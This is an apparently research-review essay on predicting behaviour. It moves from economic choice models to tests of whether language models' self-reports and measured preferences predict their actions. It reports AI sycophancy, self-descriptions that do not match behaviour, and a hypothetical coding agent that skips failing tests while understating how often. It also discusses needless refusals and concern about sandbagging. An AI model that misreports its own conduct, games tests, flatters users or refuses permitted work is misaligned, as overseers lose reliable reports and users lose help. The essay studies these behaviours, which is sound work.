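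Conditions in Boston suited this approach. The city's assignment method gives families no reason to misstate their preferences, so they don't need to guess what other families will do. The reform also changed little besides the list of available schools, so changes in expectations, which cause the failures Lucas describes, had little chance to affect the results.

### Predicting the value of a lottery

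Neither of these tests included a modern learning algorithm. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares economic theories with "black boxes", flexible prediction methods with no explicit economic structure. Both are used to predict a person's *certainty equivalent* for a lottery, the sure amount of money that the person considers as good as the lottery. Each lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise. The data come from 44 groups of subjects in 14 published papers, averaging about 2,750 answers per group.

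Expected utility theory gives each amount of money z a utility v(z), averages the utilities of the two prizes, and converts the result back into money:

certainty equivalent = v⁻¹( p · v(z₁) + (1 − p) · v(z₂) )

The researchers fit a single number, which sets how strongly people avoid risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four such numbers. It treats gains and losses separately and replaces the probability p with a weight

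w(p) = δp^γ / ( δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ )

so that people can, for example, give small chances more weight than they deserve.

One of the black boxes is a random forest. It sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no tests of their prizes and probabilities, predicts the average answer in each group, and averages the predictions from many such sortings. The other, kernel regression, predicts by giving the most weight to answers about similar lotteries.

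Andrews and colleagues first fitted each method to nine tenths of a group's answers and used it to predict the rest. Both black-box methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. Prospect theory's average error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it, without refitting, to predict the answers of another. The *transfer error* is the typical size of the resulting mistakes. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also define

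normalized transfer error = (error on group B after fitting to group A) / (lowest error of any method fitted to group B itself)

A value of 1 means the method does as well as the best method fitted directly to the new group. Across all pairs of groups, the 5th percentile was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest. The 95th percentile was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest therefore did about as well as prospect theory when transfer went well, but much worse when it went badly.

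The black boxes did badly when the lotteries changed, not when only the people did. In one of the 14 papers, subjects in 30 countries faced almost exactly the same lotteries, and among those groups Andrews and colleagues found no difference in transfer error between the methods. In three groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. A simple model predicts that the random forest's error will be 5.47 times that of prospect theory after fitting to one of these three groups, and 1.43 times after fitting to any other group.

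A stylized example in the paper shows why. Suppose the only observation is that people value a lottery with an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A second lottery pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. An expected utility model fitted to the first valuation predicts just under $11 for the second. A decision tree, the building block of a random forest, predicts $3 because that is the only valuation in its training data.

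Much of the advantage in this example comes from a basic assumption in both theories that a lottery is worth something between its two prizes. The decision tree has to learn this from data. A black box that predicted where between the prizes the answer would fall might have transferred much better, without any theory of how people feel about risk. The theories' advantage also shrank when the researchers fitted each method to three groups instead of one.

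### Predicting a driver who reacts

People also respond to whoever is forecasting their behavior. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot car that has to change lanes because trucks are blocking its way. The car does best if it merges in front of a simulated human driver, who will slow down to make room. The experiments measure how well the robot drives rather than the accuracy of its predictions.

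They compared three methods:

- A goal-based method assumes that the driver maximizes a reward made up of terms such as making progress and avoiding collisions. It infers the weight on each term by inverse reinforcement learning.
- A black-box method trains a neural network to predict the driver's next moves.
- A model-free method learns how the robot should drive by trial and error, without predicting the driver at all.

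In the first experiment, the simulated driver maximized a reward of the form the goal-based robot assumed. This robot merged successfully almost from the start, although its first data showed the driver alone on the road. It had inferred that the driver's goals included avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would make room.

The black-box robot predicted that the driver wouldn't react to it, so it waited for the driver to pass. Collecting its own data didn't help, because it never tried to merge in front, so its data never showed the driver slowing down. It matched the goal-based robot only after the researchers supplied examples of ideal merging, and it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free robot used several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

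The researchers then changed the driver so that the goal-based method's assumptions were wrong. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive version tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based robot still did better at first. With enough data, the black-box robot caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. When the researchers trained both robots with the original driver and tested them with the altered ones, the goal-based robot did better with most of them and about equally well with the others.

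These results are weaker evidence for goal-based forecasting than they seem. The goal-based robot wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so it merged in front. The merge happened to score higher because the robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead, and a correct forecast would have made the robot too cautious. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box methods will usually perform better if they have enough of the right data.

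### A black box trained on many experiments

More recent work supports that expectation for predicting people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average log loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialized models.

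Centaur also did well when the task changed. Its training data included games with two options and games with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-option game its log loss was 0.42, while a psychological model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 from guessing. Centaur had learned from many kinds of experiment, so it probably had to extrapolate less than a random forest that had seen only one pair of prizes and was tested on new ones.

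*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) combines the two approaches. A thousand American adults had answered 26 sets of questions on topics such as risk, delayed payments and sharing money. A pretrained model predicted each person's answers on one topic from their answers on the other topics and other people's answers on the topic being predicted. Its error was 17% lower than the error from predicting the median answer for everyone. The gain disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the answers on the other topics among people, so it came from consistency in each person's answers.

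He then used the pretrained model's internal representation as the input to a single utility function for all topics. With this function, 66% of predictions fell within two rows of the correct answer on the list of options, compared with 71% for the pretrained model alone and 40% for the median. The figure was still 63% when he fitted the function without the hidden topic. But "utility" here only measures how close an answer is to the model's prediction for that person, so the result shows that one formula can predict many kinds of choice and reveals little about what people want.

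### From people to language models

A model of motives thus helped most when the forecaster had little relevant data and a sound idea of what mattered to people. Developers of language models may need a model of motives less, because they can run a language model thousands of times in varied situations, while economists cannot do this with a commuter. But developers also know less about what to include in one. McFadden could assume that travel time and cost matter to commuters, and prospect theory grew out of long study of human choices. Nobody has a comparably tested list of what matters to a language model, and a utility function with the wrong features may predict new choices no better than a tally of past ones.

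People also have fairly stable interests. McFadden suggests that forecasts based on simple self-interest are often roughly right because people learn rules that keep them from acting clearly against their own interests. A commuter who picks a slow route loses time every day until she changes it. A language model may face no such pressure to choose consistently across tasks.

A method that predicts people well can still fail to predict machines. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's responses in four economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial agent's with only 35%.

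## Comparing what language models say with what they choose

A language model's statements are the easiest data to collect about it. Developers can ask it thousands of questions, including questions about situations that have never come up, and it will answer nearly all of them. Several research teams have compared such answers with what the models then chose, and most report that the two differ. Whether the answers are still useful for forecasting depends on how they differ from the choices.

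Suppose that two coding agents state how often they skip failing tests, and that their developers then count.

| Deadline pressure | Agent A, stated | Agent A, actual | Agent B, stated | Agent B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 1% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| **Medium** | 2% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **High** | 4% | 40% | 20% | 35% |

Agent A's statements are wrong by 21 percentage points on average, and agent B's by only 10. But agent A's are more useful because, although they don't match its actions, they are always too low by a factor of ten. A developer who knows the factor can multiply by it and get an exact forecast. Agent B's statements don't predict its actions, because they don't indicate which tasks are risky. To correct agent A's statements, however, the developer has to learn the factor by watching it on some tasks, and assume that the factor stays the same on others.

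It also matters whether the "action" in a study is just another answer to a question. Language models act by producing text, so there is no sharp line, but we can ask whether a forecaster would want to predict that kind of text. Chatbots often change a correct answer because a user objects, so a test of that measures something they really do. Choosing which of two imaginary people to date is further from anything a developer needs to forecast. The clearest actions are in the study by Wang and colleagues, who made their models carry out the tasks they chose.

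### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe people by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models a standard Big Five questionnaire and another about self-control. They gave each model every item 27 times, varying the system prompt (the instructions before a conversation) and the randomness of the output.

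The answers formed coherent profiles. Training models to follow instructions made their Big Five answers 40% less variable, and traits such as conscientiousness went along with self-control, as they do in people. The researchers then gave the models tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad cards cost points, so turning over more cards is riskier.
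- In a word-sorting task, the model pairs words with social groups. Pairings that follow stereotypes indicate implicit bias.
- In a confidence task, the model answers factual questions, rates how sure it is, and later rates its confidence in the same answers again.
- In a set of moral dilemmas, the model gives an answer and then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The share of answers it changes measures *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with the user.

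About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction psychologists expect from people (such as greater sycophancy in more agreeable models), while chance would give 50%.

The second figure measures resemblance to people, which a forecaster doesn't need. A link opposite to the human one, such as agreeable answers going with less sycophancy, would be just as useful if it were reliable. But the direction varied between traits, tasks and model families, so a forecaster would have to learn it for each model by watching how the model behaves. The questionnaire would then save little work.

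Han and colleagues also instructed the models to play an agreeable character. The instruction greatly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95) but had almost no effect on their sycophancy (0.03).

### Asking about the behavior itself

Much the same team then considered whether the problem was the questionnaire. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in people, the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behavior rarely exceeds 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so a trait rarely accounts for more than about 4% of the variation in a behavior.

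Psychologists have a better tool for predicting a particular behavior. The *Theory of Planned Behavior*, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, holds that people mostly do what they intend to do, and that their intentions depend on their attitude to the behavior, the pressure they feel from others, and how much control they think they have. Its questionnaires cover a specific behavior in a specific setting. A researcher might ask whether someone intends to play cautiously in the next 20 rounds of this game, rather than whether she is cautious. In people, stated intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, which accounts for 22% of the variation.

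Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and the same four tasks. Each behavior-specific questionnaire covered one of two policies, such as a cautious or a bold strategy in the card game, and measured how far the model agreed with statements about following it. Crossing 27 combinations of settings with the two policies gave 54 pairs of answers and behavior for each model on each task. The researchers scored the behavior by how well it fit the questionnaire's policy, then correlated answers with behavior within each model.

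When a model answered the questions and did the task in one conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 on the card game, the dilemmas and the confidence task, which is within the range found in people. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 or 0.07.

The researchers then moved the task to a separate conversation, where the model could no longer see its answers. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a model's behavior in the two arrangements, with all other settings the same.

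| Task | Answers and behavior, one conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one arrangement and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence** | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| **Moral dilemmas** | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| **Card game** | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| **Word sorting** | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The separate conversations are the more relevant test for forecasting, because a deployed model usually won't have just filled in a questionnaire about what it will do. They are also closer to the human studies, in which people often act some time after they answer, although a model in a new conversation, unlike a person, has no access to its earlier answers. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation across all tasks.

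### Priming or a common cause

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's answers might agree with its behavior. One is a *common cause*, a stable tendency from training that affects both. The other is *priming*, in which the questionnaire remains in the text the model is continuing and influences its later behavior. Only a common cause can make a forecast work in a fresh conversation, where the questionnaire is absent.

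The questionnaires clearly primed the models' answers to the moral dilemmas. After a questionnaire about using independent judgment, the models almost never changed an answer to match the user's. They changed 43% of their answers after a questionnaire about deferring to the user when uncertain, and 55% with no questionnaire in the conversation. An auditor who put the independence questionnaire and the dilemmas in one conversation would have seen choices that matched the models' stated independence, and would have badly underestimated their sycophancy.

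Even an unrelated questionnaire had an effect. With the Big Five items in the conversation, the models changed only 17% of their answers, and in the card game they turned over 13.2 cards per round instead of 8.9.

The confidence task is the best candidate for a common cause, since most of the correlation remained after the move to a separate conversation. But three models, with correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97, account for nearly all of it. Seven others had correlations of 0.15 or less.

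The strong negative correlation in word sorting doesn't have to mean that a model is more biased when it professes fairness more firmly. The models apparently endorsed unbiased sorting more than fast, intuitive sorting, but they followed stereotypes to about the same extent whichever policy the questionnaire named. Their behavior therefore fit the less endorsed policy better, which is a simpler explanation for the correlation. A developer can expect stereotyped sorting regardless of what the model says, but that forecast comes entirely from the earlier sorting.

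The 0.47 for the dilemmas has a similar problem. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether larger differences between a model's answers about the two policies went with larger differences in its behavior. They did in the card game (correlation 0.46) but not in the dilemmas (−0.02). So for predicting behavior in the dilemmas, a model's answers added little to knowing which policy the questionnaire had named.

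The researchers also gave the models 30 characters to play, such as a retired businessman or a racing driver. This made the models' answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but it did not produce a link between answers and behavior in any model that had lacked one.

### Questions about how language models behave

Another possible flaw in the Big Five is that psychologists designed it to describe people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

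To measure behavior, he sent each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 replies on the same five qualities. The replies count as behavior here because writing them is what the models do for users.

On average, models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.09 with the human ratings, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but its interval also included zero, and models that called themselves wordy wrote barely more than others. It was lowest for guardedness, at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

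Noise in the ratings cannot explain these results. Random error lowers any correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the ratings)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. The reliability of the human ratings was between 0.31 and 0.62, depending on the quality. Even if the models had described themselves perfectly, Contreras would therefore have seen correlations of about 0.55 to 0.78.

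His study tested whether a buyer can use self-descriptions to identify which of several models is more cautious, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments with behavior-specific questions tested whether a model's answers correspond to changes in its own behavior. His items also cover general tendencies, as the Big Five does, so the weak results don't show that a question about a specific situation would fail too.

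*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios, and people checked that each scenario matched its statement. The models' agreement with the statements still predicted their behavior poorly, and often failed to predict which models would show a trait more strongly than others.

Some of these mismatches are reasonable. A model might say that it usually favors the other person's perspective, then advise against doing so when that person's opinion is harmful. The study used human judgments about the right course of action to control for such cases. A forecaster would also need to know the exceptions, which a short statement of a general tendency leaves out.

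### Stated values and described actions

Questionnaires about values have a similar problem, and in many studies the action is only a description. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria. They took 56 values, including equality, creativity and social power, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. For each value in each scenario, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, which made 14,784 actions.

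In the test, called ValueActionLens, the model first rates how strongly it agrees with a value in a scenario and then, in a separate prompt, picks one of the two actions. For example, one action that expresses social power is deciding which health care provider the whole family should use. A language model has no family, so its pick is an answer about a hypothetical person and is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

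Shen and colleagues reduce each response to "agree" or "disagree" and measure the match with an F1 score. They code disagreement as 1, so the usual formula gives

F1 = 2 × (both disagree) / [ 2 × (both disagree) + (one agrees, the other disagrees) ]

GPT-4o-mini did best of the models, with an average score of 0.564, while GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 0.179. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 in scenarios set in the United States and 0.47 in those set in the Philippines.

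The gap was smaller than these scores suggest. GPT-4o-mini's rating and its choice of action disagreed in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15%. The F1 score is much lower than the 85% agreement rate because it leaves out the many cases in which the model approved of a value and chose the matching action.

But 85% is not a great result either. Putting the two figures into the formula implies that the model rejected a value in both parts about 740 times, and approved of the value but chose the action against it another 415 times. In total, it chose the action against the value about 1,155 times. A forecaster who ignored the ratings and always predicted the action that expressed the value would have been wrong that many times, roughly as often as one who relied on the ratings.

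*Alignment Revisited* also compares two kinds of answers. It uses 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. The researchers paraphrased each question ten times and counted how often a model endorsed each of two competing principles. They then counted how often it followed each principle in specific scenarios, where it had to answer A or B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two frequencies differed on average by 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

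Some of the differences may not be inconsistencies. In one scenario, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by hitting two other people. A model that accepts one death to save five may reasonably refuse to accept two. In another case, the model is asked whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. It is then told that it is Peter, who earns $80,000, and asked which of two women he likes. A model can believe that people generally have a preference without believing that Peter shares it. A fairer comparison is to ask a model whether models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then have it choose "she" or "he" in a sentence about a nurse.

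A large average difference also does not mean that a model's stated principles fail to predict its choices. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 endorsed a principle every time and never followed it in the scenarios, which gave the largest possible difference, 1.000. A forecaster who knew this could predict its choices perfectly by reversing its stated answer. But GPT-4.1's differences ranged from 0.061 to 1.000 across the 23 questions, so no single correction would work for all of them.

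The researchers also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. It is proportional to the extra log loss a forecaster incurs by using the stated frequencies instead of the true frequencies in the scenarios. It is especially large when a model always endorses a principle but often departs from it.

### Values in written advice

A more realistic test is to have the model write advice, which is a large part of what chatbots do, although no real user receives it. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 requests for advice about personal and social dilemmas. For each request, the model first states whether an adviser should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten Schwartz values. It then writes the advice, and a second language model identifies which values the advice supports or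 opposes.

The researchers compared the stated and expressed values with a macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for the three possible answers. They compared four models on 500 of the requests:

| Model | Advice written directly | Advice written after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
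| **Qwen3 8B** | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The statements therefore contain some information about the advice. In three of the four models, the advice matched the stated values less closely when the model first reasoned through the problem in writing. Rakshit and colleagues found that values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice.

Part of the remaining mismatch probably comes from the form of the test. A model can endorse seven values in a list, but a few paragraphs of advice will not usually promote all seven, and the test scores any value the advice omits as neutral. If a model always endorses more values than its advice expresses, a forecaster could correct for this by counting only the values it endorses most reliably. It is unclear from the scores how much this would help. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. A stricter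 test would compare the model's statements with a forecast that every reply will express the values that advice usually expresses.

The values a model expresses in writing are not very stable. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied small models (about 7 to 9 billion parameters) from five families. They inferred one ranking of each model's values from short decisions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and others from longer responses in which the model listed 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance. The ranking from short decisions correlated only weakly with the others. The rankings from lists of different lengths also correlated weakly with each other, especially when one of the lists had only five arguments.

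If a model's ranking of values changes with the number of arguments, a low correlation between its words and its choices is weak evidence that it says one thing and does another. The formula for random error implies that an unreliable ranking cannot correlate strongly with anything. Researchers should therefore measure the model's words twice and its choices twice, and check how well each pair of measurements agrees, before attributing a low correlation to a difference between words and actions.

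### Allowing "it depends"

Some of this instability may arise because experimenters demand a choice where the model has no clear preference. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on 24 models. For each model, they built a stated ranking of 16 values from abstract comparisons and a revealed ranking from 3,000 dilemmas, using a method from the earlier LitmusValues project. They varied whether the model had to choose one option or could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and excluded these neutral answers from the rankings.

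| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first change probably works by removing noise. There are 120 pairs among 16 values. If a model has a clear preference in only 50 of them, forcing a choice adds 70 answers that might depend on the wording of the question, and each counts as much as a clear preference. Neutral answers were common, making up 48% to 100% of answers in the abstract comparisons, depending on the model.

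The second change removes most of the data. Some models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, so their revealed rankings are based on the few that remained. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence about whether the models act on their values.

The size of the gap depends so much on the permitted answers that a forecaster should choose them to match the situation being predicted. It makes sense to let the model say it has no preference between two abstract values, because that is useful information. The dilemmas should offer the options the model will have in deployment. A forced choice is realistic if the coding agent must either skip a failing test or miss its deadline, but if it can also ask its user for more time, a test without that option may predict a decision it will never have to make.

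Rank correlation suits this purpose better than the average gaps in the other studies, because a constant difference doesn't affect it. But even a correlation of 0.7 does not show how often the ranking would predict the choice in a single dilemma, where each side may involve several values.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before it faced the dilemmas. The correlation rose in a few small models but fell in many others, including all the Claude models tested. It should have risen if the models acted on such rankings when reminded of them. In the sycophancy experiment, by contrast, priming models with a questionnaire about a single policy was enough to change their behavior. A ranking of 16 values may be harder to apply because it does not specify how much more important one value is than the next, or which values a dilemma involves.

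### Whether a model's statements are about itself

Even when a model's statements predict its behavior, the model may have no special knowledge of itself. Language models resemble each other in many ways. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found that all 20 models they studied had similar preferences among questions and work tasks. A model could therefore often describe itself correctly by describing a typical AI assistant.

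*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) separates these possibilities by predicting each model's behavior from other models' answers as well as from its own. The other models' answers about themselves were better predictors, scoring 0.35 against 0.24 for the model's own answers. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking it about itself. Each model's answers fit its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fit other models' behavior.

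For a developer who wants a rough forecast of a new model's behavior, it may not matter whether the model's answers draw on knowledge of itself or of typical AI behavior. Answers about typical AI behavior are useful if the new model is typical. They are least useful for finding how it differs from earlier models, which is often the reason for testing it. A study that reports a correlation between a model's statements and its behavior should therefore also report how well other models' statements predict that behavior.

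## Testing whether measured preferences carry over to separate tasks

A ranking inferred from many small choices might predict a model's behavior better than the model's self-description does, because the model never has to summarize its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues produced such rankings for 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth, and had each model choose between two at a time, usually asking each question ten times.

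There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, too many to test. A program therefore began with a random selection of pairs and fitted Thurstone's bell-curve model to the answers. It then added pairs whose fitted utilities were close together or whose outcomes had rarely come up, and fitted the model again.

The answers were coherent in several ways. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, while coin flips would produce cycles in 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. GPT-4o's ranking barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typos or placed the questions after long records of software repairs.

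Some of the rankings were disturbing. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives there,

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. Suppose that a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second. Ten lives in the first country then have the same utility as one life in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. How much this matters depends largely on whether the ranking affects anything besides the answers to such questions.

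In an early test of whether measured preferences carry over, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 37% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But a model answering such a question is still stating a preference. Two later studies used tasks less like the original preference questions.

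### Advice about donations

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured five models' preferences among 72 entities of a single kind, which they do not identify. They asked the models, labeled A to E, which of two entities has the more positive impact on the world. They asked about each of the 2,556 pairs five times and converted the answers into Elo scores.

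In separate queries, the models then advised simulated users. One user had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. Another had won $100,000 and asked how to divide it among several. A third needed help with a quiz question and promised to donate the $1,000 prize to a particular entity. The question came from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers never told the models to act on their preferences.

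The table gives the rank correlation between each model's preferences and its later behavior. For refusals, a positive number means the model refused less often when it ranked the entities higher.

| Model | Choice of donation | Division of $100,000 | Refusals to advise on donations | Correct BoolQ answers | Refusals on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 | Never refused |
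| **B** | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Never refused |
| **C** | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| **D** | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| **E** | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The correlations in the first column are unsurprising because a donor who wants to do good should give to the entity with the more positive impact, so the donation question nearly repeats the preference question. Slama and colleagues also asked the models to rank 36 of the entities in a single list, and these lists correlated with the pairwise rankings at 0.91 or 0.92. The pairwise rankings therefore predicted pairwise donation advice at least as well as they predicted a second measurement of the same preference. The comparison is rough because the numbers of entities differ, but it suggests that switching from pairs to a list changes the rankings about as much as switching the question from impact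 to donations.

The models often declined to choose an entity for the user, so the researchers repeated each request until they got a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. When model B refused, it nearly always said it had to stay neutral. Models C, D and E mostly said donating was a personal decision. Neither reason depends on which entities the user named, yet all five models refused more often when they ranked those entities low. The rankings would therefore have been more useful for forecasting refusals than the models' explanations.

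These correlations overstate how well anyone could predict a single refusal, because they compare averages over many requests. Slama and colleagues also used the two entities' scores to predict the number of attempts for individual requests. The scores accounted for 5% of the variation in attempts for model A and 31% for model D, with the other models in between.

### Answering questions for a good cause

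On BoolQ, the preferences had little practical effect even where the correlation was high. Model C's correlation was 0.64, but it answered 88.9% of the questions correctly when the prize would go to the entities it liked least and 89.5% when it would go to those it liked most. Because each figure is an average over thousands of questions, even a tiny difference can produce a consistent ordering. Knowing who will receive the money barely helps predict whether model C will get the next question right.

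The direction of the effect also varied. Model D did slightly worse for entities it ranked higher, and it did so again on a second set of 3,270 questions, so this was probably not chance. It also refused BoolQ questions more often for those entities, although it had refused donation requests less often for them. A forecaster who extrapolated from the donation refusals would have predicted the wrong direction for model D's refusals on BoolQ.

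Slama and colleagues then gave the models longer tasks and let them use a command line, Python and web search. The tasks were 53 from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 hacking exercises from Cybench. Each model worked for its five most preferred and five least preferred entities, and no model did significantly better for one group than the other.

This is weak evidence that preferences have no effect, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge. Each group had 1,325 runs on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If a model solves 70% of the tasks, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 3 percentage points on GAIA and 6 on Cybench. The experiment could have detected a large drop in effort for entities a model disliked, but not a difference as small as model C's on BoolQ.

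Slama and colleagues ran the study because they were worried about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In the published version, they report the same pattern of results and stress that they did not measure sandbagging directly.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

Multiple-choice questions leave a model little room to try harder, so *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used writing tasks, where quality can vary more. Seven models wrote short essays, grant proposal abstracts, and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English.

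They first measured each model's preferences using Mazeika and colleagues' method and four kinds of outcomes. Three involved saving some number of lives, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth was political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. Many of these choices must have been easy, since saving 1,000 people almost always beats saving one. But the utilities also predicted 92.1% of the choices between policies, which involve no such numbers.

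Next, the models wrote for a competition in which the best entry would bring about one of these outcomes. In an example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's blog post about the study, the model has to argue that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, and if its essay wins, a sponsor will pay to save 60 giant pandas. Each comparison used two versions of the same task, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third.

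Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders, without being told which outcome each was for, and a majority vote decided the winner. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test whether anything else in the prompt could change the texts' quality. The table shows how often the version in the first column won, excluding ties.

| Version | Compared with | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
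|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferred outcome** | Less preferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| **Request for great effort** | No such request | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| **Told it is "world-class"** | Told it is "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| **Harmful outcome** | No outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the preferred outcome runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with a small effect but not with one nearly as large as the effect of asking for effort. A forecaster who gave the preferred version a 51.2% chance of winning would have an expected log loss of 0.693, the same to three decimals as assigning 50%. Knowing which model had been asked for effort would lower the loss to 0.54.

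The texts themselves show the same contrast. Asking for effort made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, while offering a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. Zhou and Ackerman also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and variety of vocabulary. When the prompt asked for effort, 88% of these features moved in the direction the judges favored, compared with 53% when it offered a preferred outcome, about what chance would produce.

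### Distance from the measuring question

The utilities predict new choices of the same kind very well, and the rankings predict donation advice about as well. They predict refusals less well and the quality of the work hardly at all. Prediction seems to weaken as the new task becomes less like the question used to measure the preference.

This is probably because the nearby tasks require the model to compare the same things again. To say which of two entities deserves a donation, the model has to evaluate both, and it presumably uses whatever led it to prefer one of them before. It can answer a BoolQ question or argue for bike lanes well without considering who benefits, since the BoolQ answer depends on the passage and a good argument for bike lanes is the same whether the prize saves pandas or cockroaches. Refusing to recommend an entity is an intermediate case, because the entities are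 part of the request but the model does not have to choose one.

Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations that the models learned in training. If a model associates a charity with fraud, it may rate the charity low, advise against it and decline to recommend it, without having the goal of keeping money from it. For donation advice, a forecaster does not need to decide whether the model has such a goal, because the recommendation would be the same either way. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for tasks where the model could help an entity it prefers without being asked to compare entities.

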